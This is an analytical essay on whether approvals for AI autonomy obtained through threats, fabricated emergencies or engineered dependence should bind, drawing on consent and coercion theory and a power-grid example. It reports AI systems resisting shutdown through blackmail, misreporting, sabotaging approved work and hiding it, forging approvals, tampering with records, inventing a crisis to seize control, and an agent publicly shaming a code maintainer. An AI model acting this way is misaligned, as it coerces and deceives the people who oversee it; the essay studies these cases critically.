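# Whether human approvals obtained under engineered duress should bind decisions to deploy AI

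## What an approval does, and what it means for it to bind

AI systems run code, spend money and operate equipment, and approvals determine how much of this they may do on their own. An approval is a decision by a person or body with authority to let an AI system do something it was not permitted to do before. It can be as small as a click that lets a coding assistant delete a file, or as large as a law that opens a market to AI systems. The approver gives the approval, and the requester seeks it. The requester may be a developer, a deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), a government, or an AI system acting for one of them.

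Requesters usually gain from an approval, and some can increase the approver's need to give it. A vendor can threaten to withdraw a service, or a system can report an emergency that does not exist. In law, duress is illegitimate pressure that leaves a person no reasonable alternative to agreeing. Engineered necessity is a need to approve that someone created, worsened or invented to obtain the approval. An approval binds if everyone it affects must treat the permission as given. It is an old question in contract law and medical ethics, and a fairly new one for AI, whether an approval obtained in either of these ways should bind.

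In an invented example, an AI system at a power-grid operator is allowed only to recommend actions, such as starting a generator or cutting supply to a district, and a human controller either carries them out or declines. One night the duty director signs an authorization that lets the system take such actions on its own for 90 days.

### Approval as a normative power

The director's signature changes what the system is permitted to do. Philosophers call the ability to make such changes a normative power, which Tadros, in *Appropriate Normative Powers*, defines as a power to alter rights and duties directly. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, contrasts promising with a boulder that falls onto a path. The boulder gives a traveller a reason to swerve, but nobody created that reason by say-so. Similarly, a storm over the grid may give the operator an excellent reason to let the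 system act, but the system still lacks permission until somebody with authority grants it.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld used a broader notion of legal power, which covers any ability to change legal relations by one's conduct. *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences* points out that on this account even a lawbreaker exercises a power, since the offence gives the police new authority to make an arrest. Approval needs a narrower notion, which the philosopher Joseph Raz's definition of consent provides. As quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, Raz holds that a person consents through behaviour that they believe will change what another may do, will do so because of this belief, and will be understood that way by observers.

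Even a sound approval removes only one objection to an act and leaves any others in place. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) opens with a traveller who borrows a car with the owner's consent. Taking it may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family needs the car. Similarly, cutting off a hospital may be wrong even when the authority granted plainly covers it.

The director also differs from the car's owner. Neil Manson's *The Scope of Consent* distinguishes individual consent, which a person may give on a whim, from official consent, such as permission to build a house. An official's power comes with the role, and the official has to check whether the plans meet set criteria. Most approvals of AI deployment are official in this sense. The main exception is a user who lets an assistant into a private mailbox. Because the director's power belongs to the role, the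 director is not the only one with a complaint if someone applied pressure. Manson sets official consent aside for separate treatment, and much of the philosophy of consent also concerns individuals, so its conclusions need some adjustment before they apply to a regulator or a duty director.

Some philosophers doubt that normative powers are a distinct thing. Thomas Scanlon, as Chang reports, holds that a promise creates reasons through a general moral principle, much as other acts do. Both sides accept that promises bind, so this dispute can stay open. Chang also argues that the rules of a practice create no genuine reasons unless something justifies them, and this matters more for approvals. A gang of murderous thieves may have a rule against informing, but the rule gives nobody a reason to keep silent. Renzo similarly argues that if a power exists because it serves a purpose, we should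 expect it to work in whatever way serves that purpose. Suppose the power to approve exists so that a responsible person controls how far an AI system acts alone. An approval that the requester in effect manufactured is then a strange exercise of the power, though it is harder to say whether it is no exercise at all.

### Prediction, preference and acquiescence

A prediction that the director would sign is evidence about the director, but the director has not yet approved anything. Similarly, doctors who treat an unconscious patient sometimes appeal to "presumed consent", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* suggests reading as a claim that the patient would have agreed if able to decide. The same issue now arises in software design. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents can access, lists predicted user choices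 alongside approval rules. Such predictions may be accurate and save much time, but an operator that wants to rely on them first needs someone to approve doing so.

Wanting something is also different from permitting it. Tadros, whom Renzo quotes, observes that a person can secretly want someone else to act, but that secret consent seems incoherent. Renzo disagrees. He imagines a parent who sees on a security camera that their estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent silently waives any objection so that the son will not be a thief. This disagreement remains open for individuals but matters little for organisations, which act through signatures and records. A director who privately hopes that the system will take over has not authorised it to do so.

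Acquiescence is harder to tell apart from approval because the two can look identical from outside. In Raz's example, a visitor who walks into a park past a notice of its rules typically wants to enjoy the park and undertakes no obligation. Silence can count as consent where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a patient sees a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest. Software relies heavily on such conventions. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, thinks they are weak because people accept whatever terms a program offers, given that the terms are complex and nobody will negotiate them. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, warns that repeated confirmations of trivial steps could get users into the habit of confirming everything. A reflexive click still changes what the software will do, but it is poor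 evidence that anyone made a decision.

### Who approves AI deployment

At the lowest level, a user answers a permission prompt. Salesforce has integrated NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that limits what an AI agent can reach, with the workplace chat program Slack, so team members can approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that approval in Slack changes what the agent can reach, but its legal effect is uncertain because it isn't given through a legal instrument. An agent can therefore have technical permission to act without having legal permission.

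A deployer's grant of standing authority covers a class of actions over a period, as the director's 90-day document does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. For control systems, it proposes access that lasts only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. By that standard, the director's authority is generous regardless of how the requester obtained it.

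The developer's decision to release a model makes the deployer's grant possible. For example, Anthropic offers Claude on its developer platform, where outside firms can build their own agents with it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, lets these firms adjust the model within Anthropic's limits and pass permissions on to users, but no more than the firms themselves have.

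Regulators and legislatures consent on the public's behalf, sometimes by postponing a duty. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on high-risk AI systems, and in June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, gave final approval to delaying these obligations. They now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

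Each level of approval depends on the one above it, so a defect near the top affects the levels below. If a developer releases a model under pressure, the permission every deployer grants depends on that release, even if the deployers acted freely. A defect in one user's click to approve mostly affects only what that user approved.

### Valid, voidable and void

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right. Likewise, a valid approval actually gives the permission it appears to give. The approver's organisation cannot later treat the actions it permitted as unauthorised, and the requester must stay within the limits of that permission.

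A void approval has no legal effect from the start, whatever anyone does. The plainest cause is lack of authority. If a trainee on the night shift had signed, the grid system would have gained no authorization. Manson describes a co-owner who agrees to lend an item without knowing that the other owner has sold it. The co-owner uses the right words but no longer has the power to lend the item. The content of an agreement can have a similar result. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, notes that most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave.

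A voidable approval stays in force until someone entitled to cancel it does so. The arrangement is deliberately one-sided, since the requester is bound by the approval while the wronged approver can choose whether to keep it.

| Status | May the AI system act on it? | Who is bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes, within its scope and until it ends | Approver and requester |
| Voidable | Yes, until someone entitled to cancel does so | The requester; the approver too, unless and until it cancels |
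| Void | No, at no point | Nobody |

There is disagreement about where pressure belongs in this scheme. Contract law generally treats an agreement made under duress as voidable. Manson, writing about morality, takes the stricter view that a person who signs away a motorbike under threat of death permits nothing, and compares the signed form to a forged theatre ticket, which names a show but has no force. The difference would matter a great deal if the grid system had acted alone for three weeks before anyone discovered the pressure. If the approval was void, everything the system did in those weeks was unauthorised, including whatever kept the hospitals supplied. If it was voidable, those actions were authorised at the time, and the remaining questions are who may cancel the approval and how far back the cancellation goes.

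Renzo defends an intermediate moral category, "defective" consent, which gives permission but leaves a duty to apologise, compensate or explain. In his cases, the person receiving consent disregards whether it was given, and no one is threatened. The idea still fits an approval that permitted one night's work but left the vendor with such a duty because of how the approval came about.

Rescission means cancelling a voidable act and restoring the earlier position as far as possible. It goes further than revocation, which ends a permission from now on and requires no flaw in the original grant. Even revocation is demanding. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would have it invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated actions and, where the rules require, trigger the deletion of data. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a design in which a single revocation reaches every sub-agent that the first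 agent has set to work. None of these steps would undo a district's six-hour blackout or bring back controllers who left when the system took over their work.

The person entitled to cancel an approval can instead ratify it, by confirming it once free of the pressure and aware of the facts. That person then gives up the right to cancel. For example, a director ratifies an approval by learning that the emergency was false and still keeping the authority in place because the system has performed well. Keeping it because the vendor's threat still stands is not ratification, since the director is still under pressure. Because the power to cancel or ratify belongs to the role, a successor or a superior may exercise it. Nobody can ratify a void approval; the operator would have to give a new one.

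### Acting tonight and lasting 90 days

Whether the system may act now and whether it will still hold the authority in week ten are separate questions, though arguments about emergency approvals tend to conflate them. We already make this distinction with ordinary consent. In Manson's example, someone who says yes to a kiss has not obviously agreed to one after a twenty-year absence. If a patient consents to a treatment several times and later refuses it, the refusal is decisive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

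Some engineers build the separation into their designs. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the AgentBound framework, in which a long-lived "standing delegation" only lets the software create short-lived permissions, one for each cycle of work. Before every cycle, the software fetches the rules then in force. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives each delegation an end date and separately allows it to be revoked early. OpenAI wants every agreed scope of autonomy to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new scope.

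Whether the system may act tonight and whether it should have authority for 90 days are separate questions, and the answer to either can be yes when the other is no. If the lights will go out within the hour, there may be a case for letting the system act that doesn't depend on the signature, but that case lasts only as long as the danger does. Likewise, a valid 90-day authority may not cover a particular action tonight. The director's document settles both questions at once, which helps a requester that mainly wants the 90-day authority.

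### The grid example in six variants

The invented example can take six forms, which differ in the director's reason for signing. In each, the same director has full authority to sign and signs the same document, and an outside vendor that supplies the AI system stands to gain from its wider use.

- **(A)** A storm that nobody caused brings down lines faster than the controllers can respond.
- **(B)** The vendor threatens to cut off a service that it already owes the operator unless the director signs.
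- **(C)** The system reports a shortfall of power that does not exist.
- **(D)** The shortfall is real, but the vendor or the system let the reserves run down beforehand.
- **(E)** An outside attacker causes the shortfall, and the vendor is innocent.
- **(F)** There is no crisis. After years of reliance on the system, nobody at the operator can still run the grid by hand, and the director sees no practical way to refuse.

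At two in the morning, A, D and E may look the same to the director, who sees that power is short and has little time to ask why. C also looks the same until somebody checks the reserves independently of the system.

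## How a need for AI autonomy can be engineered

In variants B, C and D, the vendor or its system creates the director's reason for signing. These variants illustrate three of the five ways a requester can engineer a need for approval. The other two are building dependence, which may have happened in variant F, and imposing a deadline. The methods differ in what the requester does and what the approver knows when signing, and each resembles something an honest requester might do.

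| Method | What the requester does | What the approver knows | Honest conduct that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening harm | Announces a harm that it will cause if the approver refuses | Who is applying the pressure, and why | Warning of a harm that will happen anyway |
| Creating a real need | Causes or worsens a shortage or fault | That the need is real, but usually not who caused it | Offering help with a shortage that it did not cause |
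| Inventing a need | Reports an emergency that does not exist | Only the false report | Raising an alarm in good faith that proves mistaken |
| Building dependence | Makes it steadily harder to work without the system | Often everything, but too late to act on it | Selling a product that customers come to rely on |
| Imposing a deadline | Cuts the time for deciding, so as to force a decision | The time limit, but often not whether it is genuine | Passing on a time limit that events have set |

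### Telling the methods from honest dealing

The threat in variant B works only if the vendor tells the director about it, so this method is the easiest to prove afterwards. But an honest warning can use almost the same words. A vendor that says "The lights will go out unless you sign" is giving a warning if a storm is about to bring down the lines, and making a threat if it is about to cut the power itself. Someone who makes a threat controls the harm and will cause it because of the refusal. A vendor that plans to retire an unprofitable service whatever the director decides is therefore only giving a warning, even though it controls the retirement.

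Hard bargaining is closer to a threat because the speaker does control the consequence. Suppose the vendor offers a discount next year only if its system gets the 90 days of authority. A director who refuses loses a discount that the vendor never owed. In variant B, by contrast, the vendor withholds a service that the operator has a right to. Some cases fall between these, such as a vendor that declines to renew a contract the grid has come to rely on. Whether such cases count as threats or hard bargaining depends on the baseline used to judge whether a proposal makes its recipient better or worse off.

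A director in variant D who checks the reserves carefully will find that power really is short. To discover that the shortage was engineered, someone has to find out who let the reserves fall, when, and what they knew. Selling help during a shortage is ordinary business, even at a high price, if the seller had no part in causing it. A vendor that neglected the reserves through incompetence is harder to classify. It leaves the director no better off than one that ran them down deliberately, but the necessity is engineered only if someone brought it about to obtain the approval. That intent is much harder to establish than a reserve level, especially if the party in question is an AI system whose developers may not know why it let the reserves fall.

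In variant C the director could safely refuse but doesn't know it, and an independent reading of the reserves would end the pressure at once. A faulty sensor can produce the same false alarm without anyone intending it. A system can also make autonomy seem necessary using only true statements, for example by reporting that two power plants are offline and leaving out three that are ready to start. The law treats deception separately from duress, but their effect on the director is much the same.

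Dependence builds slowly, and each step may look sensible. The operator in variant F may have stopped training its controllers just because the system did the work better, in which case nobody engineered the dependence. The vendor did engineer it if it took steps whose main use was to make leaving harder, such as storing the operating records in a format that only its own system can read, or offering a lower price on condition that the manual control room closed. Habitually confirming every prompt can have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

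Deadlines mostly strengthen the other methods, because checking takes time. Nobody can find out within an hour who ran down the reserves. No one can move a deadline set by a storm, but a vendor whose offer lapses at three o'clock could extend it without losing anything, and the director can easily test this by asking for an extension. A requester can also turn a distant deadline into a close one by holding back news. If the grid needs a decision by one in the morning, a system that detects the shortage at noon and reports it at midnight leaves the director one hour instead of thirteen. Governments can also combine deadlines with threats, which is one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

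### Persuasion leaves the alternatives in place

A requester can also argue for the authority it wants, and AI systems have become very good at arguing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' opinions on British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to an AI system increased donations by more than three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser did.

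Every participant could still have kept the pound. The AI system made giving look more attractive but did not penalize refusal. If it had threatened to withhold people's pay unless they donated, it might have raised more without changing anyone's opinion of the charity. Persuasion also leaves people free to change their minds again. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on the policy questions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A director who was persuaded can reconsider and revoke the authority, but one who signed under a threat may bring on the threatened harm by revoking it.

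Persuasion needs some cooperation from the person being persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot. For some, it quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted support by about 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Although the researchers tried to prompt the subject, 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned it. Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. A power shortage doesn't need this cooperation, because it affects a director even if they refuse to discuss it.

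An argument can still become one of the five methods if its content is false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and that both were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A system that falsely convinces the director that no reserves remain has invented a need, even if the conversation was polite.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

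The best-known evidence that AI systems might apply pressure themselves comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers placed models from across the AI industry in fictional workplaces as agents with tools and a goal. In the blackmail scenario, some models facing shutdown threatened to expose an engineer's extramarital affair to prevent it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that other scenarios in the series involved corporate espionage and murder.

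The blackmail is clearly a threat of harm, and the engineer knows where the pressure comes from. However, the models used it to avoid losing what they had rather than to gain wider authority. An engineer who gives in does still let a system keep running when it was due to stop.

Anthropic later investigated why its models did this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in training. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, without the tools an agent uses. They argue that in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI tend to go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

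As a remedy, the researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar temptations. Misconduct, averaged over blackmail and two other tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

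Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios similar to the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Sonnet 4.5 may also have blackmailed less because it recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated. Training has therefore made blackmail much rarer in this scenario, but a low rate there is limited evidence of how a model will behave under other kinds of pressure.

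### Failures closer to an engineered approval

For their 2026 report, Lynch and colleagues ran new simulations with models from six developers. They adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, and usually ran each scenario only 20 times per model. The rates are therefore evidence that a behaviour recurs, but a poor guide to which model is safest. None of the four main failures is blackmail, but several are relevant to how an approval can go wrong.

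One way to engineer a need for AI autonomy is false reporting. In one study, researchers asked models to judge whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the other system had refused on ethical grounds, for instance because the work supported mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the researchers said that transcripts with this label would serve as bad examples in training future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When they said instead that transcripts labelled "compliant" would be the bad examples, it gave the wrong label in only 16.7%.

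The rates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were all below 15% under the original rule, but the researchers had chosen causes that Claude models tend to defend. A stricter definition of the labels cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Like the grid system in variant C, the judge misreported because of what would follow from its report, but it did so to protect refusals, not to gain authority for itself.

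Some models also bypassed the people in charge. In a simulated research project, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team had approved. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the approved data with zeros and reported that the work had gone to plan. In a cybersecurity scenario, Gemini read messages about a coming review that might restrict its autonomy. It implemented unauthorised security procedures, forged a supervisor's name as the approver and tried to create a record of permission afterwards. Such an approval is void because nobody with authority agreed to anything. It is not a case of duress, since the supervisor was not involved.

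A human requester can also use an AI system to put pressure on an approver. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into a vote. Many organisations give their most important approvals by board vote. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. Models that will rewrite records on request could help a vendor fabricate evidence of a shortage.

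The hardest case to classify involves an assistant called Atlas, played by Claude Opus 4.5, at a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the matter internally, and leadership told it to drop the issue. After the launch, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher who had been asking it about the affair. It told her that internal routes were exhausted, the files might soon disappear, and researchers elsewhere were relying on the result. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Atlas helped Jenny word a question, which she eventually posted in a channel that other companies could read.

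Within the story, what Atlas told her was largely accurate, so each message could pass as an honest warning to someone who checked only whether its statements were true. Lynch and colleagues saw real moral conflict in Atlas's reasoning, not calculated manipulation. But together the messages gave a frightened employee the impression that time was short and that nobody else could act. A requester trying to engineer a need would want an approver to believe the same two things.

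*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system invents a crisis to gain authority. In a simulated computer cluster, one agent may only read files in its own workspace, while another administers security. The restricted agent fabricates a system emergency and persuades the administrator to grant it wider read access, then write access, and finally full control. It then orders the administrator to destroy the logs. This is variant C in several steps, except that the approver is also an AI system.

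These tests show that some models will threaten, misreport or forge when a simulation gives them a motive, but none examines whether an AI system would create or invent a crisis to get wider authority from a person. It is also unknown how often any of these models would use threats, misreporting or forgery to gain authority, or how often a human approver would then grant it.

### The matplotlib case

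Outside the laboratory, an AI agent has publicly attacked a person who rejected its work. On February 10, 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Volunteer maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model use a computer's tools and accounts with little supervision.

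The proposal replaced a common function with faster alternatives. According to its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent used a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the automated build failed almost immediately because the alternatives handle some data differently. Tests nevertheless suggested a speed gain of about 36%, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*.

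Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The project required a human who understood any new code to be involved in submitting it, and the maintainers had set this task aside for newcomers to learn on. As Mossdorf reports in *WTF*, an article for the German technology site heise, Shambaugh explained that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for human contributors. Accepting the code would have meant approving a small exception for an AI agent.

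The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal details, and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It linked to the post under the closed request and demanded, "Judge the code, not the coder." In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change, and notes that it presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that "Research is weaponizable". It published an apology within about a day but kept submitting code to other projects.

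The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, and had otherwise sent it only short messages such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but it contained no call to attack anyone.

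This account is open to doubt. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but noted that prompting one to do it is also trivial. The operator is anonymous, and outsiders cannot confirm that the personality file is genuine. The best evidence for autonomy is the record of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Shambaugh found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. No person could have steered it throughout, but a single instruction would have been enough to prompt the attack. Shambaugh later put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent.

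These doubts matter for deciding whom to blame and how to prevent it happening again, but less for Shambaugh's position as a gatekeeper, because the post would have put the same pressure on him whoever was behind it.

The attack did not change his decision. In a March interview, published as *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh said that a public role like his requires a thick skin and that the post had not bothered him personally. He also thought he had been lucky. The agent identified itself as an AI agent, and he knew enough about the technology to recognise that the rant did not come from an unhinged stranger. He had already removed personal information from data brokers, and he had time to write a public reply the same day. Shambaugh believes such an attack would work today against the right person.

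The case fits the method of threatening harm only loosely, because the agent did the harm first and never offered to take the post down if Shambaugh accepted its request. Any force the attack had came from what he, or the next maintainer, might expect after another refusal. Shambaugh could still reasonably leave the request closed, so the pressure fell well short of duress. That conclusion would be different if the agent had found a secret that could end his career.

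Public pressure also comes from onlookers. Roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute took the agent's side, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. A maintainer with less standing among colleagues might have found that hard to withstand. The project's existing written rule about human involvement probably helped, because Shambaugh could refuse without defending a personal judgement about this agent.

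The pressure took very little effort to apply. The operator, who by their own account wrote messages of five to ten words, could remain anonymous while a named volunteer spent hours responding. The attack's failure against one well-prepared maintainer is poor evidence that gatekeepers in general will resist. Someone who gave in to a similar attack would have little reason to publicise it, so the known cases are likely to be those in which the gatekeeper refused.

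## When pressure counts as coercion

The attack on Shambaugh put him under pressure without coercing him, because he could reasonably leave the request closed. It is harder to say whether a vendor coerces a director who signs at two in the morning. Nearly all philosophical accounts of coercion agree that a robber with a gun coerces his victim, but they disagree about someone who first worsens another person's position and then offers relief, as the vendor may do in variant D. Once power is short, the vendor's proposal seems only to give the director a new option.

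### Nozick's conditions

Most modern work on coercion goes back to an essay that the American philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a university course handout, reconstructs his conditions. P is the person who applies the pressure, Q is the person under it, and A is the act that Q gives up, which for the director is refusing to sign. P coerces Q into not doing A if:

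1. P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A.
2. The threatened consequence makes A substantially less attractive to Q.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q gives up A.
5. Q does so at least partly to escape the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has made the threat.
7. Q would be worse off doing A and suffering the consequence than not doing A.

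Several of Nozick's conditions deal with awkward cases. The sixth deals with a gunman who shouts, "One more step, and you are dead!" at someone who stops because he takes the shout as a warning about a loose rock overhead. The hearer is being careful and has not given in to anyone. The seventh deals with a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word. You may well stop talking, but you would have lost nothing by going on.

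The third condition separates threats from warnings, such as a vendor's notice that it will retire a service whatever the director decides. One disputed case is an employer who really would rather close the factory than deal with a union, and says so to sway the workers' vote. Nozick's reasoning suggests that this is a warning, because the employer makes the announcement to influence the workers but would close the factory for other reasons.

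These conditions fit variant B well but variant D poorly. A director who doesn't know who ran down the reserves doesn't know that anyone has made a threat, so the sixth condition isn't met. Oddly, a vendor could therefore avoid the charge of coercion by hiding what it did.

### The expected and the morally required baseline

Even if the director knows everything, it remains unclear whether the vendor is making a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that threats and offers have the same form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick separates the two by asking what would happen in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than this baseline, and an offer if it would leave them better off.

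The word "expected" can refer to what people predict or to what morality requires. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one morning to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer if we compare it with what usually happens, because the slave would otherwise be beaten anyway, but it is a threat if we compare it with what morality requires, because nobody should beat the slave at all.

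In another of his cases, a rescuer sets a condition for saving a drowning man. This is a threat if people normally save the drowning, because the rescuer would be withholding help the man could expect, and an offer if people normally let them drown.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the course of events without beatings, so the owner is making a threat. A drug addict may prefer the predicted course, in which a dealer sells the usual dose for $20. If the dealer now also demands that the addict beat someone up, the dealer is making a threat too, even though morality doesn't require the dealer to sell any drugs. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that critics object to giving the recipient's preference such a central role.

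The predicted baseline works especially badly when the person making the proposal created the need for it. Suppose someone throws a swimmer into deep water and then offers a rescue in exchange for the swimmer's life savings. The proposal improves the swimmer's situation if we start from the moment the swimmer is in the water, but if we start a minute earlier, when the swimmer was safe on the bank, it is part of a sequence that leaves the swimmer much worse off. A vendor could exploit this by letting the reserves run down for months. The shortage would then be the predicted state of the grid, and any proposal to relieve it would count as an offer.

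### Frankfurt, Wertheimer and Feinberg

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, objected to Nozick's baseline in 1973. According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), from the same course, his objection is that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they normally were, but is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead compares the proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. This test correctly counts the merchant's proposal as an offer, but its result in variant D depends on what counts as the intervention. If the intervention is only tonight's proposal, the district would have gone dark without it, so the vendor is making an offer. If it also includes the vendor's earlier draining of the reserves, there would have been no shortage without it, so the vendor has made the director worse off.

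Frankfurt also thinks that refusing someone a benefit can amount to a threat when the proposer has that person in their power. This requires that the person can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid serious harm, and is offered unfair terms. A vendor that demands 90 days of authority for one night's electricity might meet all three conditions. But the innocent vendor in variant E might meet them too, because none of the conditions depends on who caused the need.

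Frankfurt's account of coercion is stricter. A threat coerces only if it arouses a desire that the victim cannot control, as when someone with a pathological terror of bees will do anything to avoid a sting. Someone who hands over a wallet because it is the sensible thing to do is not coerced in this sense, and neither is a director who calmly works out that signing is the best choice. Frankfurt is interested in when people stop being responsible for their actions, and few other philosophers accept his condition. It is also hard to see how the condition could apply to a regulator or a company board, which decides by procedure.

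Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the standard starting point for more recent work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His test for coercion has two parts. The proposal must be wrongful, meaning that the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right. It must also leave the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, though it would hardly justify committing a murder. The legal definition of duress has much the same two parts.

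Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, uses two cases adapted from Wertheimer to show why rights seem to matter to coercion. A private pharmacist charges a reasonable $50 for medicine that a customer urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, who must dispense the same medicine free, demands a $50 bribe for it. Both customers have to pay $50 or go without, but only the second could reasonably demand the money back. The vendor in variant B resembles the corrupt pharmacist because it is selling the director something it already owes.

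Wertheimer's test is hard to apply when rights are unclear. Suppose a passer-by demands $10,000 to save a drowning person. If the passer-by has a duty to attempt the rescue, the demand is a threat by the moral baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that throwing someone overboard plainly violates their rights, but that it is less clear whether refusing an easy rescue does. If it doesn't, then under the test the passer-by can demand an exorbitant price without threatening or coercing anyone.

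In 1986, Joel Feinberg thought that even a real offer could coerce. In his example, a lecherous millionaire will pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child only if she has sex with him. The millionaire gives her an option she didn't have before, but Feinberg held that he coerces her because she "has no choice" except to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. Feinberg at first required the coercer to have taken control of the victim's options. He later seems to have relaxed or dropped this requirement, since the millionaire did nothing to make the woman poor or her child ill.

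Feinberg measures coercion by the pressure on the victim, which avoids the problem of baselines. However, his account also implies that an extremely tempting offer can coerce, as can a threat to pat someone on the back if that person is terrified of it. In variant D, his account makes the vendor's earlier conduct irrelevant, because the director would be under the same pressure whether the vendor had drained the reserves or had come to help after a storm. Surely that difference should matter when the operator later decides what to do about the signed document.

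### Offers from the person who caused the need

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argues that whether an offer is coercive depends largely on what caused the person to need it. In his main example, a factory owner kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a bad job that will keep him from starving. The owner of the island's only other factory finds the worker and makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the worker but only the kidnapper coerces him, since only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

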